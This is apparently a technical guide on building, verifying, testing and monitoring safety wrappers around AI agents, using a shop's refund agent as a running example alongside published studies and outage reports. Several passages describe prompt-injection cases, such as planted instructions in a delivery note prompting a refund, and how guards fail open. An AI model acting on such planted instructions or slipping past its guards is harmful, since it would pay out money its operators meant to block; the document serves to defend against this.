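### The Collins taxiing demonstration: contracts between parts

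Proving a whole system correct at once is usually too hard. Engineers instead give each part an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They then prove that every part's assumptions follow from the other parts' guarantees, and that the guarantees together imply the safety property.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an example from the aerospace company Collins. A neural network steers a taxiing aircraft by estimating from camera images how far it is from the centre line. Nobody can trace the network's behaviour to written requirements, so conventional monitors make their own estimates from GPS, image processing and inertial sensors. A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager uses it to command normal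 speed, a slowdown or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

The Collins team used a tool called AGREE to verify the contracts between the parts. They generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the generated parts were correct. To test the design, they trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The presentation shows a few such runs but gives no failure rates. The safety argument also still depends on the monitors' estimates being accurate enough.

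In the shop, the classifier's contract could assume messages of at most 8,000 characters and guarantee an answer of "allow", "block" or "unknown" within five seconds. The wrapper's contract would assume an answer within that time and guarantee that the wrapper pays no refund without an "allow". If someone later lets the classifier take 30 seconds, a contract checker reports the mismatch before the change goes live. Neither contract guarantees that the classifier's "allow" is correct, because nobody could prove that.

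Contracts become harder to write as the task becomes more open-ended. The presentation *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* sets out contracts for an aircraft's control systems. Flight management, for example, assumes valid inputs and guarantees that the aircraft stays in safe airspace. Where the contract is specific to the mission, the presentation lists both the assumption and the guarantee as "TBD".

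### Rules and proofs for language-model agents

Papers on language-model agents use "formal" to mean several different things. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language with precisely defined rules and a way to enforce them, but it proves nothing about the code that evaluates them. Each rule specifies an event, some conditions and a response. Before a bank transfer, for example, one rule checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to confirm.

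With hand-written rules, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe programs from a coding agent. It also kept a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, though the robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1, which has long been superseded, wrote the robot's rules, they caught about 71% of the risky cases.

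An AgentSpec rule takes effect only if all its conditions are true, and an action that matches no rule goes ahead. A condition that wrongly returns "false" can therefore let an unsafe action through. The shop could reduce this risk with a rule that stops any refund unless all the guards have returned "allow".

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a written security request into a Python function, along with conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets those conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again. Once the function is in use, another call to a language model reads the agent's text and extracts the facts the function needs, such as the recipient of an email.

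On a benchmark of attacks against agents, attacks succeeded between 50% and 64% of the time on average without a defence, depending on the agent's model. VeriGuard reduced this to zero for all four models. A simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action directly, also reduced it to zero, but agents completed fewer tasks with it than with VeriGuard (40% compared with 63% when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash). When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the proof, so the proof was not responsible for the drop. A proof could still rule out errors that the benchmark didn't contain, but these results don't measure that benefit.

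VeriGuard tested different responses to violations of the same verified policy. When the wrapper only told the agent about a violation and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded, because the agent could still carry out unsafe actions. When the wrapper also blocked the offending tool call, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed slightly more tasks. Ending the task also stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. A proof about the policy function is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the wrapper also responds correctly to the function's output.

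Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon for writing permission rules. It denies every request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. Cedar's developers proved such properties for a mathematical model of the language. The proof doesn't cover the production code, which they test against the model with random inputs.

Cedar also skips any policy that causes an error during evaluation, which can lead a wrapper to allow a request it should block. Suppose the shop permits all refunds and separately forbids those above £50. If a request arrives without an amount, the forbidding policy causes an error, so Cedar skips it and allows the refund. Cedar can detect this mistake in advance if the shop declares which fields each request must have and validates its policies and requests against that list. The shop can also put the limit inside the permission,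 so that an error makes Cedar skip the permission and deny the refund.

### A proof for the refund guard

The shop's refund guard is small enough to prove by hand. While a refund is in the state "checking", the permission rule, the refund limit and the classifier each return allow, block or unknown. The wrapper then moves the refund according to this table:

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
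| Checking | All three guards return "allow" | Allowed |
| Checking | At least one guard returns "block" | Blocked |
| Checking | No guard returns "block", but at least one returns "unknown" | Unknown |
| Allowed | The wrapper calls the payment system | Refund issued |
| Blocked | None | Stays blocked |
| Unknown | None | Stays on hold for staff |

Three guards with three possible verdicts each give 27 combinations. One leads to "allowed", 19 to "blocked" and seven to "unknown". Each combination appears in the table exactly once, so it always has exactly one next state.

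We can show that no path leads from "unknown" to "refund issued" by listing every state that the wrapper can reach from "unknown". No event leads out of "unknown", so the list contains only "unknown" itself. A model checker does the same for larger systems. It follows every possible transition until it finds no new states, and prints the path if it reaches a forbidden one.

Now suppose a developer adds a retry handler, because most classifier timeouts are brief. The handler moves the refund from "unknown" to a new state, "retrying", and calls the classifier up to three more times. If the classifier answers, the refund goes back to "checking". If it never answers, the handler returns an empty list of problems, which the wrapper reads as "allow". The model checker now finds a path:

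unknown → retrying → allowed → refund issued

The developer repairs the handler so that a refund goes to a final state, "held for staff", when the retries run out. The model checker still reports a failure, but with a different path:

unknown → retrying → checking → allowed → refund issued

This path is harmless, because all three guards allowed the refund in the second round. The original property was right for a wrapper without retries but is too strict for one with them. The shop should instead prove that the wrapper issues a refund only if every guard returned "allow" in the latest round. With the repaired handler, "refund issued" can follow only "allowed", and "allowed" can follow only a round of "checking" with three "allow" verdicts. The handler must discard the verdicts from earlier rounds, or the wrapper could issue a refund under a limit that staff have since lowered.

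The proof covers the table, but the code may contain transitions that the table lacks. For example, the classifier's reply may arrive after the timeout, and the code that receives it may change "unknown" directly to "allowed". The shop can use the idea behind ModelPlex to check each change of state against the table as the wrapper runs, and hold the refund if the table doesn't include that change.

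### What the proofs leave open

A developer can prove that a wrapper follows its rules even when those rules misstate the policy. Suppose the written policy lets the agent refund up to £50 for damaged goods, probably meaning £50 per order, but a developer turns this into a limit of £50 per call. The shop can prove that the code implements this limit, yet the agent can still pay out £3,000 in 60 calls. Scott and colleagues separate the question of whether a monitor enforces the intended property from whether its code matches its specification, and CopilotVerifier checks only the second.

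The risk is greater when a language model writes the specification. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's proofs are useful only if the user checks that the generated conditions match their intent. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking such specifications for type errors and contradictions, tracing them back to the requirements, and comparing them with how the system behaves. Contradictions deserve particular attention because if a function's starting conditions can never all be true, there is no case in which the code could fail, so a verifier will accept any code.

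Guards also depend on facts they can't observe. A rule may allow refunds only for broken goods, but the guard has no way to inspect the kettle. If the agent fills in a field called "damaged", the proof covers what the guard does with that field but not whether its value is true. VeriGuard has a similar weakness, because a language model supplies the facts to the verified function. The shop should read the amount and order number directly from the tool call and take the price from its own records. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors give only partial information about their state, but no sensor can measure how far a customer's story is from the truth.

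Learned guards are the hardest to prove anything about. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* lists the obstacles: the networks are large, they have no formal specification, and small changes in their surroundings can alter their output. Proof is sometimes possible for a small network with a precise task. Cofer (2023) reports an analysis of a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Unlike distances and headings, planted instructions can't be defined by a formula, so the evidence for the shop's classifier has to be statistical and come from tests.

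### Simple guards and learned guards

A guard simple enough to prove correct may miss much of what a learned guard would catch. Cofer raises this problem for aircraft, asking whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network they protect. Miculicich and colleagues compared several guards on a test of which web actions a user's profile allows. Hard-coded rules caught 58% of the forbidden actions, while VeriGuard, which uses a language model to read the facts, caught at least 99%. Llama Guard 3, a learned guard trained for more general safety problems, did worse than the hard-coded rules, catching 13%.

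The shop can use both kinds of guard, because they can do different jobs. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* analyses a system without its neural network and works out what the network's output must satisfy for the system to stay safe. The shop can go further by computing its limits on the amount and the card from the order records, and proving that they hold whatever the classifier returns. The classifier can then look within those limits for deception, which no fixed rule could recognise.

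The shop usually has two unsafe refunds a day, and each one that gets past the classifier loses £400. A classifier that misses 10% of them therefore leaves an expected loss of £80 a day. If the proved rule lets every unsafe refund through but reduces the average loss to £38, the rule alone leaves an expected loss of £76 a day, and the rule and classifier together leave £7.60. If the classifier stops catching any unsafe refunds and nobody notices, the expected loss rises to £76 a day with the rule, or £800 without it.

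## Testing the wrapper by making it fail

The proof for the refund guard assumes that a classifier timeout reaches the wrapper as "unknown". In the running system, whether it does depends on a network library, a gateway's settings and error-handling code that rarely runs. The shop can test this assumption by making the classifier time out and checking whether a refund goes through.

Engineers call this fault injection, and they used it on processors and memory long before agents. Netflix extended the idea to live services, where it became known as chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied it to the evaluation of agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that engineers inject faults because many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

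### How to run the tests

An injector is a small program that sits between the wrapper and a guard and alters what passes between them without changing the wrapper's code. The shop needs an injector at each of its four guards and one at the staff queue. An instruction to an injector specifies which call to affect and what to change, such as "delay the classifier's reply to the next refund by 20 seconds".

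Each test needs items that the shop already knows how to treat correctly. One could be the honest £38 claim for the broken kettle, and another a £38 refund that the agent proposes because of instructions planted in a delivery note. The unsafe item must be one that only the guard under test would stop. A planted request for £3,000 would be a poor test of the classifier, because the refund limit would block it even if the classifier failed. The test should also include an order lookup, because otherwise a wrapper that stopped everything would pass.

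For each fault, the tester then takes these steps:

1. Run the items without the fault and check that the wrapper treats each one correctly.
2. Write down what the wrapper should do under the fault, using the response the shop chose in advance.
3. Inject the fault and confirm that it took effect.
4. Compare what reached the payment system and the customers with the written response.
5. Remove the fault and check that the wrapper finishes the waiting work exactly once.

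Confirming that the fault occurred matters because a test in which nothing broke looks just like a test that the wrapper passed. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing simulated robots, checks that each fault occurred before judging the robot's behaviour. It also judges safety separately from task success. In 82 of its runs, the robot finished its task but violated a safety requirement on the way.

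The evidence in step 4 should come from the payment system's own records. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes crash tests of a governance layer for agents. All 60 runs reported success, even though some designs had carried out an action twice.

A hold also needs testing with several actions at once. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined five agent frameworks that can pause an action until a person approves it. In all five, another action from the same step could take effect during the pause. With live models in control, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. The shop should therefore have the agent propose a refund and a message saying "your refund is on its way" in the same turn, and check that if the wrapper holds the refund, it holds the message too.

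*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends triggering test crashes at a named point in the program, because a crash two seconds into a task hits whatever the program happens to be doing. The most informative point is often just after an outside system has acted and before the program records the action, which is one of the points Xu used in the recovery study. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends including a control that should fail. The shop could run every test on a copy of the wrapper that treats "unknown" as "allow", and if that copy passes the crash test, something is wrong with the test.

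The shop should run these tests on a copy of its system with a test version of the payment service. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a fault injector for tool calls that is restricted to such environments and labels each injected response, so that testers can tell injected faults from real ones in the logs. Fixed random seeds, as in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), let a tester repeat the same faults after a repair.

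### A test table for the shop

These six tests come from the shop's failure list. The two £38 refunds are the honest one and the planted one. The classifier has a five-second time limit.

| Fault | How to cause it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold every classifier reply for 20 seconds | The lookup continues. Both refunds wait once the retries run out, and a late "allow" releases neither |
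| Crash | Stop the classifier after it receives a refund but before it replies | The log shows "unknown", staff get an alert, the lookup continues and both refunds wait |
| Malformed verdict | Replace the reply with empty text, "allowed", or an error page with a success code | The log shows "unknown" each time, and the wrapper pays neither refund |
| Stale rules | Approve a new limit of £30 but leave the old £50 rule file in place | The wrapper reports the wrong version and pays nothing until it loads the new file. It then blocks £38 and allows an honest £20 refund |
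| Overload | Answer half the classifier calls with "too many requests" | Actions with a verdict proceed normally, the others follow the outage policy, and retries are spread out |
| Unavailable fallback | Shut down the staff queue while the classifier is also down | Refunds stay on hold, customers get a reply that promises no time, staff get an alert by another route, and no case is missing when the queue returns |

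In the delay test, the tester should read the payment records well after the 20 seconds are up. Khan found frameworks in which an action took effect after the program had reported a timeout, and a tester who stopped looking at five seconds would miss this.

The last test already combines two faults, because a broken fallback has no effect until another fault triggers it. Six faults make 15 pairs, few enough to test them all. The shop should start with pairs that a single event could cause. For example, a gateway failure could cut off both the classifier and the staff queue.

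### What published fault tests cover

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected faults into the guards of five multi-agent applications, as well as into the tools, models and messages between agents. They tested ten types of fault and a fault-free control on five inputs per application, for 275 runs. They compared each faulty run with a clean run on the same input to confirm that the fault had left its expected sign. When the sign was missing, they repaired the injector and kept the case, because dropping such cases would have left mainly the easy ones.

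Five language models then read the logs and tried to name the fault. The best model ranked the correct fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. Every model listed a tool that returned an error among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 runs. The only guard fault was a forged "pass" on a request that the guard should have blocked, and no model listed it in more than one of 25 runs. Giving the models a clean log for comparison did not help. A forged "pass" looks exactly like a real one to anyone who doesn't know that the request was unsafe, so the shop's tests need items with known answers.

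*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests how agents react to faulty tool responses. The program records an agent's run with working tools, then replays it with one tool response changed. A developer can add a fix and rerun the same fault to see whether the failure disappears. The paper's 120 scenarios cover 12 types of fault, including timeouts, stale data and planted instructions. Of the five agents tested, the best passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77.

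Most failures involved bad data that arrived without an error. One task was to find India's current population, and the altered tool returned the 2011 census figure, with the year attached. Three of the five agents reported it as current. On the 40 scenarios of this kind, the best agent passed 29 and the weakest 13.

Adding retries to the weakest agent raised its score on timeouts from three out of ten to ten out of ten. But the injector changes only one response, so the second attempt reaches a working tool. Retries would not fix a ten-minute outage. With all the repairs switched on, the timeout score was only six, so a developer who tests each repair separately can miss interference between them.

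Few published tests make the guard itself fail. AgentCheck changes only tool responses, and *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) lists model calls, tools and messages between agents as its injection points. Zhang and colleagues include a guard but only forge its verdict, and they measure whether someone reading the logs could notice, not whether the application stays safe. Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, comes closer by testing an approval gate, which Wang also built, with faults including crashes, reused approvals and requests competing for the same quota. A team that wants to know how its own wrapper handles an error page from the classifier will have to run that test itself.

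### Damaging the rules on purpose

Fault injection tests how the wrapper handles a broken guard, while mutation testing checks whether the test suite would detect a broken rule. The tester makes a copy of the wrapper, called a mutant, that contains one small, deliberate error, and runs the whole test suite on it. If at least one test fails, the suite has caught the mutant. The suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it catches.

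Suppose the shop has just two tests of refunds: the wrapper must pay £38 and block £3,000. The limit is £50.

| Deliberate error | £38 test | £3,000 test | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the limit | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| Change £50 to £500 | Passes | Passes | No |
| Change "up to £50" to "under £50" | Passes | Passes | No |
| Treat "unknown" as "allow" | Passes | Passes | No |

The suite catches one of the four mutants. Tests at exactly £50 and at £50.01 would catch the second and third, and the crash test would catch the fourth.

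Researchers have long used the method on access-control rules. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes mutants that turn a permission into a prohibition, and others that add a rule to test what happens when no existing rule applies. A wrapper's default in that case often determines whether it fails open or closed.

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, applied mutation testing to a program that checks evidence files and refuses inconsistent ones. Hill deleted each of the 112 statements that could refuse a file, one at a time, and for 75 of them every test still passed. Fixing four known bugs and adding a test for each barely helped. The fixes added seven new refusals, bringing the total to 119, but the tests caught the deletion of only two of these and still only 37 of the original 112. Writing a test for each refusal whose deletion the tests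 had missed raised the number caught to 112 of 119.

This was one program, and Hill wrote both it and the tests. Still, the result suggests that a team should not rely on adding a test after each incident, since that leaves the rest of its rules as untested as before. The method also can't reveal a missing check, because it works by deleting existing ones, and one of the four bugs was a check that nobody had written.

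The testing tool can fail too. Hill's tool once counted every mutant as caught and reported a perfect score because two tests were already failing before it deleted anything. A tester should first require the whole suite to pass on the undamaged program. Some mutants make a program run forever. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes checks on whether agents have finished their work, recommends giving each mutant a time limit and counting any that exceeds it as caught.

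#### Testing the forbidden action

Ordinary tests of an agent are poor at detecting lost restrictions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 mutants (deliberately altered versions) of ten agent systems and ran the agents 29,601 times. One mutant gave an agent that answers airline customers' general questions permission to change their seats, which the original system forbade. In 177 cases, the mutation let an agent make a forbidden call. Three ordinary kinds of test suite, including one that checked whether agents completed their tasks, caught 40% to 56% of these cases. When a mutant deleted a restriction but didn't grant the matching permission, they caught 19% to 28%.

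An agent seldom tries a forbidden action unprompted, so a missing restriction rarely changes the outcome of a normal task. A fourth suite, which prompted the agent to make each forbidden call, caught every mutant, though Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only mutants that this suite could catch. The shop can also test its rules by sending forbidden calls straight to the wrapper, without using the model, so that a test can't pass just because the model declined to make the call.

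### Who should write the test cases

Someone who writes a guard and then tests it tends to think of the same failures both times. *Bounded Loops* gives the example of a check for invented legal citations. The check had a list of known series of law reports, searched a document for citations to those series, and compared each one with the list. An invented citation to a series that wasn't on the list never matched the search, so the check passed the document. Tests that only used citations to listed series would not have revealed this flaw.

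The work found 47 defects in which a check passes because the thing it should examine is missing. Another check required accounts to balance and every transaction to have a category, so deleting all the transactions satisfied it. The shop's tests should therefore include an empty message, an empty rule file and a refund with no amount.

The person who writes the test cases should get the written policy and a description of the tools, but not the guard's code or its earlier tests. In Zabolotnii's study, cases written this way exposed gaps that the author's own cases had missed. *Bounded Loops* enforces the separation in software, with a test that stops the build if the program that generates defects reads or runs a check. *Bounded Loops* acknowledges that someone who writes both the program and the checks will still remember one while writing the other, so it is still better to have a different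 person write each.

Test versions of outside services need the same care. If the test payment service accepts a second refund for the same order but the real one refuses it, or the other way round, the results won't show how the shop would behave in real use.

### Three measures of a guard's effect

Once the tests have run, the shop needs to summarise what the guard gained and what it cost. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for this. Each test item gets a safety score, *S*, for how safe the outcome was, and a mission score, *M*, for how much useful work the system did. The measures are averages over all the test items:

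- Safety gain = average of (*S* with the guard − *S* without it)
- Residual hazard = average of (*S* with a perfect primary model − *S* with the guard)
- Availability cost = average of (*M* without the guard − *M* with it)

In the simplest version, *S* is 0 if the guard allows an unsafe item and 1 otherwise, and *M* is 0 if the guard stops a harmless item and 1 otherwise. Safety gain is then the share of all items that are unsafe and stopped, residual hazard is the share that are unsafe and allowed, and availability cost is the share that are harmless and stopped.

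Suppose the shop tests 1,000 refunds, 50 of them unsafe, with a classifier that misses 10% of unsafe refunds and blocks 2% of harmless ones. It then repeats the test with the classifier down, once under each policy.

| Condition | Unsafe stopped | Harmless stopped | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier working | 45 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
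| Down, failing open | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Down, failing closed | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.950 |

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to 0.050, the hazard without a guard. The availability cost of 0.950 overstates the harm of failing closed, because this scoring counts a refund delayed by ten minutes as if it were lost forever. By the shop's own cost estimates, failing closed is still the much cheaper policy when 1 refund in 20 is unsafe.

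The results also depend on the mix of items. The shop included many unsafe refunds in its test to measure the miss rate, but on an ordinary day only 1 in 500 refunds is unsafe. With that mix, the working classifier's residual hazard falls to 0.0002, and its availability cost is about 0.020. The shop should therefore measure the two error rates in tests and apply them to the mix of refunds in its real traffic.

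A guard can look good on one measure and poor on another. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, with a monitor that stops the car when the camera images look unreliable. When they scored the monitor on whether it caught the detector's errors, it had a safety gain of 0.187 and an availability cost of 0.065. When they scored it on what happened to the car, it prevented only half the accidents, and the availability cost was 0.80 because a single alarm ended the trip. A false alarm on one message could likewise end a customer's whole conversation, so the shop should count finished requests as well as correct verdicts.

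Adding monitors can make a system safer but less available. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that, in a test of a vision system for landing aircraft, three monitors together correctly rejected about half the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose the classifier stops every unsafe item in a test. Its miss rate could still be above zero, and the number of trials determines how far above. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

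(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean trials, it is 0.1%. A classifier with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of having no misses in those trials. One miss in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%.

Only unsafe items count as trials, because a harmless refund can't reveal a miss. At two unsafe refunds a day, the shop would need 1,500 days, or about four years, to collect 3,000 from ordinary traffic. It therefore has to construct most of its test cases, which makes the bound harder to trust.

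Constructed cases are often close copies of one another. Running the same message through a fixed classifier 3,000 times amounts to one trial, and changing only the customer's name adds little. Zabolotnii first reported results on 280 cases, then found that most were near-copies and rebuilt the set as 174 distinct ones. These are still not a random sample of real agents' mistakes, so Zabolotnii reports the counts without estimating a failure rate in service. Similarly, repeating a crash test may reveal a fault that depends on timing, but it does not show how the wrapper handles a different kind of crash.

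The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose the classifier misses 0.1% of attacks of the kinds the shop tested, but half of attacks written in a language the test set lacked. If one real attack in ten is in that language, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%. That is 51 times the bound, even though the shop ran the test correctly.

An attacker makes this worse by choosing the inputs. Someone who learns about the gap will send only the new kind of message, which the classifier misses 50% of the time. The attacker can also resend any message that has worked. The 3/*n* bound doesn't cover these attacks, so the shop should also pay people to look for messages that get through, and keep the fixed limits that hold whatever the classifier returns.

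## Monitoring, updating and repairing a wrapper in service

A wrapper that passes its tests can later stop working when someone edits a rule file or lets an access key expire. Many such failures are silent, so the shop has to check for them while customers are using the agent.

### Looking for silent failures

The simplest check is a heartbeat, a short message that the classifier sends every few seconds to show that it is running. If the heartbeats stop, staff get an alert. But this check can miss faults in the wrapper, because the classifier can keep sending heartbeats while the wrapper treats all its replies as "allow".

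The shop can test more of the system with a probe, which is an item with a known correct verdict sent through the live guards by the same route as real traffic. The £38 refund request with planted instructions would work, on a dummy order whose card cannot receive money. If the request reaches the payment system, something along the route has failed. The shop also needs a harmless probe that should pass, to catch a guard that blocks everything. Probes should vary in wording and contain nothing that identifies them as tests, or a rule might treat them differently from customers' messages.

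To find refunds that bypass the wrapper, the shop can compare the payment provider's list of refunds with the wrapper's log each night. Probes can't find them because they take the normal route. If the provider paid 1,000 refunds and the log has a full set of "allow" verdicts for only 996, four went out unscreened. The shop should separately count the lookups it deliberately lets through during outages.

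A change in the block rate is another warning sign. The classifier normally blocks about 12 refunds a day, ten of them wrongly. If the blocks are independent, a day without any has a probability of e⁻¹², or about 1 in 160,000, so it almost certainly means something has changed. A day with 25 or more has a probability of about 1 in 1,500, so an alarm set at 25 would go off by chance about once in four years. However, a classifier that stopped catching unsafe refunds would still block the ten harmless ones, and only the probe would reveal the problem.

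#### Logging what the agent proposed

Chauhan and Pendyala (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, show why a wrapper that counts blocked actions should also log the actions the model proposes. They let language models control HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic over several servers. Every ten seconds, the model could change a server's share of the traffic or drain a faulty server, which stops new requests from going to it. Fixed guards allowed at most three actions per step, including at most one drain, and limited how much a share could change. The guards dropped or reduced anything that exceeded these limits.

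The log recorded both the plan the model proposed and the plan the system executed. Over 224 runs with 15 models, the guards fired on 1.63% of steps. The rate rose from 0.56% with three servers to 2.38% with nine, partly because a model with only one faulty server has no reason to drain two at once. The normal block rate therefore depends on the task, and the shop should reset its alarm thresholds when it gives the agent new tasks.

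Three models never triggered a guard, although their proposals differed. Two were very good at isolating faulty servers, while the third, the smallest in the study, never drained a server.

A third explanation for a count of zero is a broken guard. The shop can check for this by reapplying the refund limit each night to every logged proposal. If a proposal broke the limit but the agent's refund went through unchanged, the guard failed. Chauhan and Pendyala counted firings in a similar way, by checking the raw plans against the limits. They ran every model with the guards on, so their study doesn't measure how many errors the guards prevented.

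### How often to probe

Engineers who maintain emergency shutdown valves have a similar problem, because a valve stuck open looks normal until someone needs to close it. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) calls such failures "dangerous undetected". *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Lundteigen and Rausand) derives the average share of time that a device spends in this state.

Let λ be the rate of silent failures and *T* the time between tests. The chance that the guard fails during one interval is about λ*T*. The failure is about equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts *T*/2 before the next test finds it. The expected hidden downtime per interval is therefore λ*T* × *T*/2, and dividing by the length of the interval gives:

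average undetected downtime ≈ λ*T*/2

Suppose the shop's classifier fails silently once every 200 days. If the shop checks it every 30 days, the classifier is down without anyone knowing 7.5% of the time (30/(2 × 200)). With hourly checks, that falls to about 0.01%. The table applies this calculation to the shop's 730 unsafe refunds a year.

| Time between probes | Undetected downtime | Unsafe refunds a year during it | The same, plus four-hour repairs |
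|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7.5% | 55 | 55 |
| 1 day | 0.25% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 hour | 0.01% | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| 1 minute | 0.0002% | 0.001 | 0.6 |

The last column assumes that refunds continue during repairs, which adds λ times the repair time to the downtime. Probing every minute instead of every hour then barely reduces the downtime. The shop would do better to hold refunds as soon as a probe fails. Lundteigen and Rausand likewise exclude repair time when the equipment is in a safe state during repair.

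The approximation is accurate only when λ*T* is small. The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*), gives 7.1% for the 30-day case. With 400 days between checks, the approximation gives 100% and the exact formula gives 57%. Both formulas assume a constant failure rate and a guard that is as good as new after each test. Software fits the first assumption poorly because it often breaks when someone changes it. The shop should therefore also probe the guard after every change. The averages are also of little use against an attacker who waits for the guard to fail.

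A probe also finds only the faults it exercises. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen split failures into those that the regular test reveals and those that stay hidden until a fuller overhaul. Suppose hourly probes reveal 80% of the classifier's silent faults, and the shop runs the full test suite every 90 days to find the rest. The hidden 20% alone cause 0.2 × 90/(2 × 200), or 4.5%, downtime. Probing every minute would barely change this, but running the full suite every 30 days would reduce it to 1.5%.

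Tests can also cause faults. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list equipment that staff disconnect for a test and then reconnect wrongly. Similarly, staff may forget to take a guard out of monitor mode after a trial.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

A rule update can break every copy of a guard within seconds, a common-cause failure that running the copies on separate machines does not prevent. This happened at Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score each request for signs that it came from a bot, and website owners can block bots based on the score. The model reads a list of traits to consider from a file that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes because attackers change tactics quickly.

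According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), a change to database permissions on 18 November 2025 made the query that builds the bot-detection file return duplicate rows. The file normally held about 60 traits, but the new one exceeded the software's limit of 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, couldn't handle an oversized file, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Websites that blocked bots treated this as a real score, so they also blocked people.

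An automated test detected the problem about three minutes after the first errors, but the team needed another two hours to become confident of the cause. The database was partway through an upgrade and sometimes still produced a good file, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This pattern looked like an attack, as did the coincidental failure of Cloudflare's status page. Staff at the shop could diagnose a similar fault faster if the log recorded which version of the rules produced each verdict.

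Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing further outages, concludes that the proxy should have used validated default settings and let traffic through. By May 2026, Cloudflare's general approach was to "fail stale" first, rejecting an unreadable configuration and keeping the last good one. If there isn't one, its systems fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot detection. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes this kind of choice as a trade-off between security and reliability. A site operator who relies on bot scores to stop fraud might reasonably choose to fail closed.

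Failing stale, which means running the old version when an update fails, suits the shop's classifier because last week's version still catches most attacks. It suits a refund limit less well. If managers lower the limit from £50 to £30 because of a fraud and the new file won't load, the shop will keep paying the refunds they wanted to stop. The shop should keep the old version when a routine update fails, but hold refunds if the update was meant to tighten the rules. It should also set an expiry time on any stale version, because a failed update could otherwise go unnoticed for months.

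### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to Falcon's detection rules crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

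CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that could check up to 21 inputs, although Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never needed to read it. The July update contained a rule that did check the 21st input. A separate validation program approved the rule because it was also written for 21 inputs. Falcon then tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

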